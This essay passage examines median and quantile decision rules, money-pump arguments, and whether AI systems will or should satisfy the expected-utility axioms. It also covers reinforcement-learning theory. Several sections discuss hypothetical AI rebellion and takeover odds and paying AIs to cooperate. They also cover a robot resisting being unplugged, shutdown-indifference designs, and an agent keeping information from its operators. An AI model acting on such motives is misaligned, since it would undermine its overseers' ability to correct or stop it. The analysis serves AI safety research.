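Some disasters are too rare to reach the middle of the distribution even over a lifetime. One of Armstrong's commenters described a policy with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony. If the chance of the worst outcome were 1% over the agent's whole life, and no common danger called for the same precautions, the agent would give up nothing to remove that chance. Armstrong suggests adding hypothetical choices to the calculation so that such events count for more. But someone then has to decide how many to add, which amounts to judging how bad the event is, and the median was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

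The argument also holds only if the risks are independent. A hundred copies of bet 1 on the same roll have a median of +$100 and a mean of −$100, and adding more copies never brings the two closer together. The same is true of disasters that strike many people at once. If a million people each face a 1% risk of death, the mean number of deaths is 10,000, whether the risks are independent or come from a single event that would kill everyone. The median is about 10,000 in the first case but zero in the second.

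Compounding is another exception, which Kendiukhov raises against a similar convergence result from 2009. When independent gains multiply instead of adding up, the median moves away from the mean rather than towards it. A player who starts the coin game with $1,000 and stakes everything on each of a hundred tosses has a mean of about $131,500 but a median of about $5, so the median is the better warning of the likely loss. Other commenters worried about distributions with outcomes so extreme that the variance isn't finite. Armstrong replied that the average distance from the mean still limits the gap between median and mean whenever there is a mean, although this doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks as quickly.

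A more serious difficulty is that the agent chooses its own policy and has no reason to keep the standard deviation small. Suppose it can take bet 1 on up to a hundred rolls, deciding after each whether to continue. Stopping after one roll gives it a median of +$1, but planning to continue until it is $2 ahead gives it a median of +$2, because it has a 50.3% chance of succeeding. (The chance s of ever getting $1 ahead satisfies s = 2/3 + s⁶/3, since a loss on the first roll leaves the agent $6 short. So s is about 0.709, and the chance of getting $2 ahead is s². The limit of a hundred rolls makes almost no difference.) Otherwise it uses all hundred rolls and finishes about $105 down on average, so the mean of this plan is about −$51.

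The median stays within a standard deviation of the mean here too, because the standard deviation is large. The table's reassuring figures are for an agent that takes a fixed number of bets. An agent that can respond to results can do slightly better in just over half of its possible lives by doing terribly in the rest, and it should do so under the whole-life median rule.

### Medians of medians

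The remaining option keeps forward-looking choice and dynamic consistency but drops the premise that a gamble resolved in stages is equivalent to one resolved at once with the same overall chances. The agent works backwards. It finds the median result of the last stage, treats that as a sure amount when taking the median of the stage before, and so on.

De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, develop this into a full theory for any quantile. A plan's value today is u(c) + βQ, where c is current consumption, β is a discount factor below 1, and Q is the t-quantile of the plan's value tomorrow. They first considered taking the quantile of the total over all future periods, but they show that this leads to reversals, in which a person can find X at least as good as Y whatever they learn tomorrow and still prefer Y today. The mean never leads to such reversals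 because the average of tomorrow's averages is today's average, which is not generally true of quantiles.

The die-bet pump fails if the agent takes medians in stages. Once the agent has escaped the $5 loss, bet 1 is worth +$1 to it and taking no bet is worth $0. Beforehand, its chance of escaping is two-thirds, so the median value of its plan is +$1 with bet 1 and $0 with no bet. It therefore prefers bet 1 at both points and refuses the trader's first swap. De Castro and Galvao prove that such preferences are always dynamically consistent, and conclude that an agent who has them cannot be money-pumped.

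The quantile model is useful to economists because it separates how much people dislike risk from how willing they are to shift spending between years. In the standard theory, one number often fixes both. In the quantile model, t governs the first and the shape of u governs the second. An older way of separating the two, due to Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, can lead people to accept lower lifetime utility in every possible state in order to reduce risk, a problem the quantile model avoids. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, use the model to work out how people save when returns are uncertain and which wages job-seekers accept.

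### Selling a change of schedule

An agent that values a project stage by stage, using the median result at each stage, can choose badly even when nobody is tricking it. Suppose a project has two steps that must both succeed, each with a 60% chance. Once the first step has succeeded, the median result is success, so the agent values that position as a certain success. It has a 60% chance of reaching that position, so it values the whole project as a certain success too, although the actual chance is 36%. With ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the agent is just as confident, but the project has only a 35% chance of success.

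The agent makes the opposite mistake about second chances. If one success in two attempts is enough, and each attempt has a 40% chance, the chance of succeeding is 64%. But the agent values the second attempt as a failure, so it values the first as a failure too.

Someone who controls when information is revealed can charge for changing the schedule. Suppose an official draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent holds a ticket that pays $100 if the number is low enough. The official can announce the number at once or first say whether it falls below some cut-off.

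| Winning numbers | Cut-off announced first | Chance of winning | Agent's value, one announcement | Agent's value, two announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 36 | 60 or less | 36% | $0 | $100 |
| 1 to 64 | 40 or less | 64% | $100 | $0 |

The agent would pay $99 for an extra announcement if it held the first ticket, and $99 to prevent one if it held the second. Either way, its ticket wins on the same numbers as before, so it ends up $99 poorer whatever the official draws. It can know everything about the offer in advance and still accept.

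This doesn't contradict the consistency theorem, because de Castro and Galvao assume a fixed sequence of events, and the trader is selling a different one. They could also reply that people do care when they learn things, and that their model allows for this. But suspense is a poor explanation for a $99 fee when the two announcements might come a second apart. An agent that refused on principle to pay for schedule changes would no longer be choosing by its medians of medians.

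Other alternatives to expected utility have a milder version of the same problem. In *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, Stomper and Vierø (2015) looked for cases in which rank-dependent utility could value lotteries stage by stage, as expected utility can. They found conditions so restrictive that they describe their finding as an impossibility result. With r(q) = q² and utility proportional to money, the first ticket is worth $12.96 on either schedule, but the second is worth $40.96 with one announcement and $29.44 with two.

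### What each repair gives up

People don't settle on one of these repairs. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment in which people chose among lotteries that resolved in several stages. Changing the probabilities affected how often they broke dynamic consistency or treated staged chances differently from one-stage chances, while changing the prizes affected how often they departed from forward-looking choice. More than a quarter of participants satisfied independence but still broke two of the dynamic principles.

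For a median maximiser, the repairs compare as follows.

| | What the agent gives up | What it must keep track of | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | Forward-looking choice | Risks it has escaped | Its choices depend on when it started planning |
| One policy for life | Forward-looking choice | Every choice it might ever face | It ignores rare or shared disasters, and may chase losses |
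| Medians of medians | Equivalence of staged and one-stage chances | How its risks divide into stages | It pays for changes of schedule that alter no payoff |

The whole-life policy is resolute choice with the earliest possible starting point. Of the three repairs, medians of medians is the weakest answer to the money-pump argument, since the agent can still lose money for certain with full knowledge of the offers. The other two do answer it, so the argument can't show that everyone who violates independence is open to exploitation. But a median maximiser who relies on them has to let past dangers affect present choices, which is hard to justify unless the median is worth protecting. The mother who refuses to toss again can cite fairness as her reason, but an agent that chases its losses for a 50.3% chance of being $2 ahead has no comparable reason.

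## Whether AI systems must or should satisfy the axioms

Besides asking whether the median, or any other rule that violates independence, is worth defending, people who build AI systems must ask two further questions. The first is whether capable systems will come to satisfy the axioms whatever their designers intend, and the second is whether it would be good if they did. These questions need separate answers, because a system might come to satisfy the axioms against its designers' wishes, or fail to satisfy them despite careful training.

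### The coherence argument

Researchers in AI safety often predict that capable systems will satisfy the axioms, based on what they call a coherence argument. They argue that an agent loses resources if others can exploit it, and that competition, training or the agent's own self-improvement will remove whatever makes it exploitable. They also claim that only an agent that maximises expected utility is safe from exploitation. They conclude that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, or at least behave as if they do.

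Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave an early version of the argument that AI systems will come to satisfy the axioms. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Rivals in a market look for such weaknesses and profit from them, and natural selection works against them in animals, but both pressures act only on weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. Omohundro thought self-improving AI would go further, because a system that inspects its own design can look for every possible weakness and remove it, if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

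The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the axioms in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), often using examples that need no adversary. In one, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better to refuse every trade. Yudkowsky calls such a strategy dominated. If someone's trades are not dominated, he argues, we can describe them as trading at consistent rates, and a set of consistent rates is a utility function. To defend independence, he uses a money pump based on a version of Allais's choices. He concludes only that if humans can't see an advanced AI defeating its own aims, probabilities and utilities are the obvious way to describe it, at least approximately.

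The prediction matters because many people have drawn alarming conclusions from it. In Omohundro's example, a chess-playing robot resists being unplugged, since it can't win games while it is off, and tries to acquire more computers to play on. *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, says such tendencies will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

### What would push an AI towards the axioms

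Gustafsson could dismiss the rarity of clever traders because he was arguing about what rationality requires, which shouldn't depend on luck. But that rarity matters for predictions about AI systems, because an agent loses money to the die-bet pump only if a trader knows its decision rule, finds it facing a suitable risk, and makes offers both before and after the risk resolves.

The trader also has to know what the agent values. *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of an agent that pays to travel from one city to another, then to a third, and then back to the first. This looks like a preference cycle if the agent cares about where it is, but it may care about the journey.

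Defenders of the argument can answer that capable AI systems will deal with other capable systems that look hard for weaknesses, and that some losses need no exploiter. Omohundro's driver, for example, wastes fuel even if no one exploits it. This answer works better for cycles than for violations of independence, because the median maximiser wastes money only if it changes its plans one way before a risk resolves and the other way afterwards. That could happen without a trader, but only in a much narrower set of circumstances.

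Training, like competition, can discourage only the losses that occur during it, so a system that never meets the die-bet pump in training gets no direct correction for being vulnerable to it. Omohundro replied that a self-improving system will find the remaining weaknesses itself. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that humans wouldn't notice the mistakes of a much more capable system. That may be true, but it is a weaker conclusion, because a system with no flaws that humans can spot may still not maximise expected utility.

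The appeal to self-improvement also has a gap. A system that redesigns itself will judge redesigns by the preferences it already has. Suppose a median maximiser can make itself safe from money pumps either by starting to maximise expected dollars or by choosing the plan with the best median and sticking to it. By definition, no plan has a higher median than the second option. If bet 1 is the only bet on offer, sticking to the median plan gives a median of +$1, while maximising expected dollars means declining the bet and getting $0. The agent would therefore make itself resolute and go on violating independence.

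### Safe from exploitation, with gaps in its preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems cited for the claim that only expected-utility maximisers are safe from exploitation, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation, and neither is Savage's. Dutch-book theorems are, but they constrain only degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, comes closest to supporting the claim. It states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero chance. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

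The theorem also allows any probabilities, so it doesn't rule out the median. A median maximiser that accepts bet 1 behaves like someone who maximises expected dollars and thinks the chance of rolling 1 or 2 is below one-sixth. Its choice is undominated, even though the die is fair and the true chance is one-third.

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Such a person might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, leaving them a dollar worse off than when they started.

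Their preferences don't force them to make the second swap, however. They can avoid it by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires people to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and that they know what offers are coming and plan ahead. Suppose someone turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy forbids B because it is worse than A. If C were even worse than B, both would be worse than A, and a person who planned ahead would have taken A in the first place. So they can take C without regretting B.

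Thornley's policy is the modest kind of resolute choice, which helps people with preference gaps but not median maximisers. It also makes choices depend on history. Someone who once owned the egg must refuse the second swap, but someone who has only ever owned the album may accept it.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an AI whose preferences have gaps. The pumps also assume forward-looking choice, which *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects for the same reasons as updateless decision theory. A commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On Yudkowsky's looser definition, a coherence theorem says that if an agent avoids some particular way of defeating its own aims, we can view it as consistent in some particular way. There are certainly theorems like that,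 but to predict that AI systems will maximise expected utility, we need theorems that cover all four axioms and rest on assumptions that AI systems will meet.

### Utility over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion may be true but uninformative. The agent that bought both die bets and then paid to get rid of them lost 30 cents and gained nothing. But if we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those trades, and 0 to every other history, the agent maximises expected utility perfectly. A robot that only twitches can be described in the same way. If utility can depend on everything that ever happens, predicting that an AI will maximise some utility function rules out almost no behaviour.

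Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah. Grace defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent that cares about money and wastes it has a reason, by its own standards, to change. But only agents that already care mainly about results, and not about the steps that lead to them, have this reason, so the money pump argument presupposes the kind of goal it was meant to predict.

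The prediction has no content until someone says which outcomes the AI cares about, and that is hard to find out from outside. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) poses to mathematicians the question of how much of an agent's goals and beliefs we can recover from its behaviour.

An AI that satisfies all four axioms could be harmless or dangerous, even if it cares only about its final resources. Whether it is dangerous depends on the shape of its utility function, which the axioms don't specify and designers may be able to influence.

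### What designers gain from the axioms

Independence makes it easier to divide up a plan. Suppose one part of an AI system plans for a supplier failing, and another part plans for the supplier delivering. If the system maximises expected utility, each part can choose its plan without knowing the other's. If the system uses medians, the right choice in one branch depends on what happens in the other, as it did when bet 1 came with a shared risk.

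Dividing work among copies that all act at the same time is harder. If a company runs two copies of a median maximiser and offers each copy a different one of the die bets, both copies accept, and the company holds a pair of bets with a median of −$4. Copies that maximise the company's expected dollars would both decline without consulting each other. But this advantage comes from valuing every dollar equally, which the axioms don't require. Copies that maximise the expected square root of the company's wealth would also need to know what the other copies were doing.

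The axioms also help designers predict what a system will do in situations they can't test. A tester who saw how a median maximiser ranks Gambles A, B and C on their own couldn't tell how it would rank them if each had the same chance of being replaced by a disaster or windfall. An expected-utility maximiser would keep the same order.

The sophisticated median maximiser pays to have offers withdrawn and to stay ignorant of risks. An AI system that chose this way would sometimes have a motive to stop its operators from giving it information or new options, which gives designers a further reason to avoid the rule.

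### Which axiom each proposal gives up

Designers also have reasons not to build a system that maximises the expected amount of some resource. A tiny chance of a vast payoff can dominate such a system's choices, and its estimates of tiny chances and vast payoffs are the most likely to be badly wrong. Designers may also want a system to be cautious, or indifferent to being switched off. There are separate proposals for each of these aims, and most of these proposals satisfy the independence axiom.

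| Proposal | Aim | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Utility that levels off as resources grow | Prefer modest, likely rewards to unlikely fortunes | None |
| Gaps in preferences | Leave some choices to humans, or not resist shutdown | Completeness |
| Absolute priority for shutdown commands | Never disobey one for the sake of a task | Continuity |
| Rank-dependent utility | Give less weight to unlikely gains | Independence |
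| Medians | Ignore unlikely extremes | Independence and continuity |

Garrabrant has also proposed geometric rationality, which replaces some ordinary averages with geometric ones. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a defender of risk-averse AI said that this theory seems to reject independence, whereas utility that levels off is compatible with independence. Quantilizers, also mentioned in that discussion, choose at random from some top fraction of the available actions, ranked by expected utility, rather than maximising a quantile as their name might suggest. They do this to avoid the extreme actions that a maximiser might pick.

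### Risk-averse AI

The most developed proposal for cautious AI is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill. Suppose an AI wants something its developers never intended, such as paperclips, and values each extra unit of resources equally. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it the universe, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperative. An AI that values each extra unit much less than the last would cooperate for a far smaller share.

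Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). An AI with CARA maximises the expected value of u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers the gamble to a sure $37.

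Suppose this AI starts with nothing and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and a 51% chance of receiving its pay if it cooperates. Rebellion has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. Cooperation is better if 0.51 × u(pay) is above 0.5, which requires pay of about $394. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is roughly 10 cents a day. With α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about stakes of $1,000, and cooperation is better only if its pay is above about $3.94 million.

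Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A less risk-averse AI, with α = 0.01, would cooperate.

Thornley argued in 2023 that advanced AI need not maximise expected utility, and now recommends training it to approximate a particular kind of expected-utility maximiser. These positions are consistent, because the first is that satisfying the axioms isn't necessary for safety from money pumps, and the second relies on it being sufficient. Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to rank-dependent utility partly because of this safety, since an AI that noticed it was exploitable might reason that it should abandon its caution.

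CARA also has an advantage for copies that act separately. A CARA agent values a lottery X the same as a sure amount of −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)], where E is the average. If X and Y are independent, the average of e^(−α(X+Y)) is the product of the separate averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. So the sure amounts add, which medians don't do even for independent bets. The even chance of $100 is worth $38 to the agent, and a hundred such gambles on separate tosses are worth $3,800. A copy therefore doesn't need to know which independent risks the others have taken, and trainers can tell whether it chose correctly without knowing how rich it thinks it is. According to Thornley and MacAskill, the only other agents that ignore independent background risks are risk-neutral.

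The drawback of this stability is that the CARA agent would rather have $4,000 for sure than the hundred tosses, even though the tosses have a 97% chance of paying more than $4,000 and pay $5,000 on average. A median maximiser would take the sure $40 over a single toss but the hundred tosses over $4,000, which many people would find more sensible.

Under CARA, exaggerated estimates of how much the AI could win don't distort its choices, but small errors about its chances still can. A payment of $394 is enough whether the AI thinks the universe is worth a trillion dollars or a trillion times that. But if the AI raised its estimated chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 52% while still expecting only a 51% chance of being paid, no payment would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme fails for systems nearly certain they could take over, and hope to make deals with less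 powerful ones first.

Under CARA, utility has an upper limit, but its only lower limit is set by what the AI has to lose. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AI systems up to thousands of times the minimum, partly to leave a margin for error. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 expects $394,000 in pay, and someone threatens to take all of it, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding. By the formula for sure amounts, the AI would give up about $391,000 to remove the threat. If it had only $394 to lose, it would pay far less than a cent. So generous pay and strong risk aversion together bring back Pascal's mugging, with a threat in place of a promise. A lower α would avoid this but raise the minimum payment.

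Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this kind of risk aversion into four open-weight language models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They gave a frozen copy of each model descriptions they had written of a risk-averse character, including the formula for u. They trained the original model to answer open-ended questions about risky decisions as the copy would, without showing it the multiple-choice format used for testing. In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and chooses between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. If it doesn't win, it loses the $70,000. CARA with α = 0.01 favours the first option, although the second is worth about $665,000 more on average.

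When the question format changed, the best-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the CARA option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. For two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The largest Gemma model became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles in every question that tested for this. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. Tests like these cannot show what a system would do if it had a real chance of taking over.

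### Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an AI system that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what that utility is. The system can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the human approve it or switch the system off. They prove that the system always leaves the decision to a fully rational human. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the system leaves the decision to them only when it is uncertain about what they want.

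Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking a human who never makes mistakes is worth 6, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot asks if e is below 40%. But if the robot is sure that the action is worth 10, asking can only reduce the expected value. This reasoning relies on expected utility.

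Incomplete preferences matter when the robot uses people's choices to learn what they want. Developers often show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. The robot treats this as a mistake, infers that the human is unreliable, and becomes less likely to ask. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare the answers, and representing their preferences with several utility functions instead of one.

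Such preferences can satisfy independence. If someone prefers X to Y only when two expected-utility calculations both rank X above Y, independence holds for the same reason it did for the committee of three, and only completeness fails.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* notes that some proposals for making AI systems accept shutdown also rely on gaps in the system's own preferences. The aim is an agent with no preference between being switched off early and late. If the agent were merely indifferent, a small reward for staying on would make it prefer the later shutdown. With a preference gap, a small reward doesn't create a preference, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to keep the shutdown button from being pressed.

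Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown commands absolute priority over tasks. Their robot compares plans by how well they obey the command, and considers the task only to break ties. A robot that instead added points for obedience to points for tasks would disobey whenever the task was worth enough. For example, it would ignore a command worth 1,000 points to finish a task worth 1,001. Mathematicians call the priority scale non-Archimedean, because no number of task points adds up to one point for obedience. It violates continuity but not independence, since mixing two plans with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change which is better on obedience or on the task.

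Absolute priorities cause problems when the robot is uncertain what its plans will lead to. Suppose plan X finishes the task but carries a 1.5 in a million chance that the robot will miss a shutdown command, while plan Y does nothing useful and carries no chance of this. If obeying shutdown commands has absolute priority, the robot must choose Y. Plans rarely carry exactly equal chances of disobedience, so the task will hardly ever affect what the robot does. Treating nearly equal chances as tied would make the priority less strict, but a rule of that kind produced the cycle among Options D, E and F.

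A designer could instead tell the robot to ignore any chance of disobedience below one in a million. The robot still chooses Y, because plan X's chance of disobedience, 1.5 in a million, is above the limit. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the robot runs at all. Plan X's chance of disobedience falls to 0.75 in a million, and the robot prefers X. This repair removes the cycle but violates independence, because the coin toss changes the robot's preference even though it affects both plans equally.

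## The axioms in trained AI systems: training objectives and measured choices

Common training methods suit some ways of ranking plans better than others. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions lead to a high total. Because the total depends partly on chance, designers have to choose whether to aim for a high average, a high median or something else, and they nearly always choose the average. The standard method would not work for the median, because it relies on the independence axiom.

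### Learning by working backwards

The method treats a task as a series of states. In each state the system picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give the rule for the best achievable average in a task with a fixed number of steps:

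Q(x, a) = E[R(x, a)] + Σ p(x′) max Q(x′, a′)

The value Q of taking action a in state x is the average reward for that step plus the average value of the states that might come next, assuming the system picks the best action in each of them. The system calculates these values from the last step back to the first, because the last step has no later rewards to consider. If it doesn't know the probabilities, it can estimate the values from experience, which is called Q-learning. A task with 20 steps and two actions at each step has over a million possible sequences of actions, but if it has only ten states, the system only has to calculate 400 values, one for each combination of step, state and action.

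Suppose a system's objective is the highest median total. There is a one-third chance that it loses $5 and the task ends. Otherwise, it chooses whether to take bet 1. Working backwards from that choice, it takes the bet, which has a median of +$1. Its median for the whole task is then −$5, although declining the bet would have made it $0. Recording every possible result of bet 1, not just the median, wouldn't help, because the system rules out declining before it factors in the $5 loss.

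Marthe and colleagues proved that working backwards finds the best plan for a statistic only if the statistic meets two conditions. The first is essentially the independence axiom, which is necessary because the system chooses in each state without considering what would have happened in the others. The second is that adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse the ranking of options, because the system chooses without considering the reward it already has.

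The median meets only the second condition, and the expected square root of total reward meets only the first. For example, someone who maximises the expected square root and has no money prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers the gamble if they already have $100.

Among continuous statistics, only two kinds meet both conditions. One is the mean, and the other is exponential utility, (1/λ) ln E[e^(λR)], where R is the total reward. With λ = −α, this is the formula for the sure amount that a CARA agent finds as good as a gamble. So the risk aversion that Thornley and MacAskill recommend for AI systems is also the only kind that a system can learn exactly by this method without extra memory. (This assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If they count for less, the system needs a different α at each step.)

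Some developers use other statistics in the backward calculation anyway. Marthe and colleagues note that this can speed up learning and raise the average reward, although it doesn't optimise the chosen statistic. A median of medians can also be calculated step by step, but it is a different objective from the median of the total reward.

### What a median learner has to remember

One remedy is to give the system a record of the reward it has received so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* that, with this record, a system that tracks whole distributions of results can maximise any expected utility in a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. This includes expected square-root utility and the chance of reaching a target. The researchers also trained a single system to finish the video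 game Pong with whatever score they specified within a range.

To get the best median, the system needs a target total as well as the record. In the example, the record shows $0 when the system reaches the choice, and this doesn't stop it from picking bet 1. It has a two-thirds chance of finishing with at least $0 if it chooses nothing, but only a 4/9 chance of finishing with at least +$1 if it chooses bet 1. The highest total it can reach with a better than even chance is therefore $0, which is also the best median. A designer could find the best median in any short task by trying one target after another.

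Maximising the chance of exceeding a target can fail in tasks with no fixed end. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a system that can either collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing for now. Its objective is to maximise the chance that its total reward, with later rewards discounted, is above zero. Waiting one more step never lowers this chance as long as the system eventually collects, so a system that decides one step at a time can wait for ever.

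Another remedy is to track a quantile level. In *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017), the value of a state also depends on this level, which can be thought of as the total probability of bad results that the system can ignore. A median maximiser can ignore up to one half. The initial $5 loss has a probability of one-third, which leaves one-sixth. The rest of the task has a probability of two-thirds, so the level there is 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or one quarter. From then on, the system should maximise its 0.25-quantile, which is −$5 for bet 1 and $0 for doing nothing, so it does nothing.

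This is a form of resolute choice that a computer can carry out. The system doesn't need a full history of the dangers it has escaped, because the current level contains all the information about them relevant to its choice.

Early versions of this method required known probabilities to divide up the allowance. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) corrected the derivation and treated the lower end of the quantile interval separately. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a way to learn from experience alone. For each state, the system learns the best quantile it could secure at every level, then treats that list as a lottery by drawing a level at random. In the example, after the system escapes the loss, the best it can secure is $0 at levels below one-third and +$1 above, so its list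 is equivalent to a one-third chance of $0 and a two-thirds chance of +$1. Including the initial risk of loss gives −$5 with chance 1/3, $0 with chance 2/9 and +$1 with chance 4/9. Neither choice produces this lottery, but its median of $0 is the right answer.

Hau and colleagues used a grid of levels to set upper and lower bounds on the true value. They proved that their method converges and tested it on problems small enough to list every state in a table. So designers can train a system to maximise a median, but it must learn and store more than one that maximises an average.

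### The axioms behind reward

Many reinforcement learning researchers accept Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which states that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a goal must be like for this to be true. It describes a goal as a set of preferences over histories (records of everything an agent observes and does) and over lotteries between them.

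If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function exists, and we can define the reward for an event as the amount it adds to utility. But that amount may depend on everything that happened earlier, and standard methods need a reward that depends only on the latest event. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, about timing. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two histories the agent gets, and one must begin with a chore. If the agent doesn't discount the future, the axiom requires it not to care which one. If the agent does discount, the axiom fixes how much less it cares about what follows the chore.

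In one example, the best policy needs memory. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. An agent that scores a policy by subtracting more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, which it can't follow without remembering what it first received.

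Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and note that designers can fix it by adding the first result to the state. That works for this game, but penalising variance also violates independence. Under mean minus variance, a sure 4 is better than a sure 0. Mixing each half and half with 0 reverses the preference, because the first becomes an even chance of 4 or 0, which scores −2, while the second still scores 0. No utility function over total rewards can therefore represent this rule, however much history the state includes.

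Goals that limit an average also violate independence. Suppose a company wants as much revenue as possible from a delivery robot that may use at most one battery a day on average. A long route earns $100 and uses two batteries, and a short route earns $60 and uses one. The company has to choose the short route. But if there is a 50% chance that the robot will stay in the depot, the long route uses one battery on average and the company prefers it. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate continuity too.

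*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that designers who express a goal as a reward rule out options that can't be compared and values that can't be traded off. This excludes two of the proposals for safer AI, gaps in preferences and absolute priority for shutdown commands, unless designers change the training method. The theorem is about which goals a reward can express, so a system trained on a reward may still choose in ways that no utility function fits.

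### When raters' preferences cycle

Developers of language models often have no obvious reward for a good answer, so they fit a score θ to each answer using people's choices between pairs of answers. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of someone choosing answer i over answer j is e^θᵢ/(e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that this model underlies the reward models used in training and many tests in which one language model judges another.

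Raters' majority preferences can form a cycle, as those of Condorcet's three voters did, and a single score for each answer can't represent a cycle. Suppose raters compare answers A, B and C, and the share who prefer answer A to answer B equals the chance that Gamble A beats Gamble B, and likewise for the other pairs. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores give the following predictions.

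| | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 54% |
| B over C | 67% | 54% |
| C over A | 56% | 43% |

The scores rank A first and predict that most raters prefer A to C, although most prefer C. A language model trained to get the highest score would learn to give answer A, and the scores would not show the cycle.

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, does not use scores. Developers train a model to predict how often raters would prefer one answer to another. They then train the language model to produce a mixture of answers that no other answer beats on average. Game theorists call this mixture a Nash equilibrium, because if two copies of the language model both used it while competing to give the answer raters prefer, neither could gain by switching.

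For the three answers, this is the same mixture Brandl and Brandt propose for choosing at random among the three gambles, with A and C each three times as likely as B. In practice, developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, so the model only approximates this mixture.

This uses the raters' votes better than a score that gets one comparison backwards. But each user sees only one answer, and whichever it is, most raters would have preferred one of the others. If the cycle exists because three groups of raters have different tastes, choosing each answer according to the user's group could do better than any mixture.

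### Testing language models on the axioms

Training on rewards or comparisons doesn't guarantee that the resulting model's choices satisfy any of the four axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for each.

| Axiom | Typical questions | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same choice twice, with the options swapped | A different answer, or a refusal to compare |
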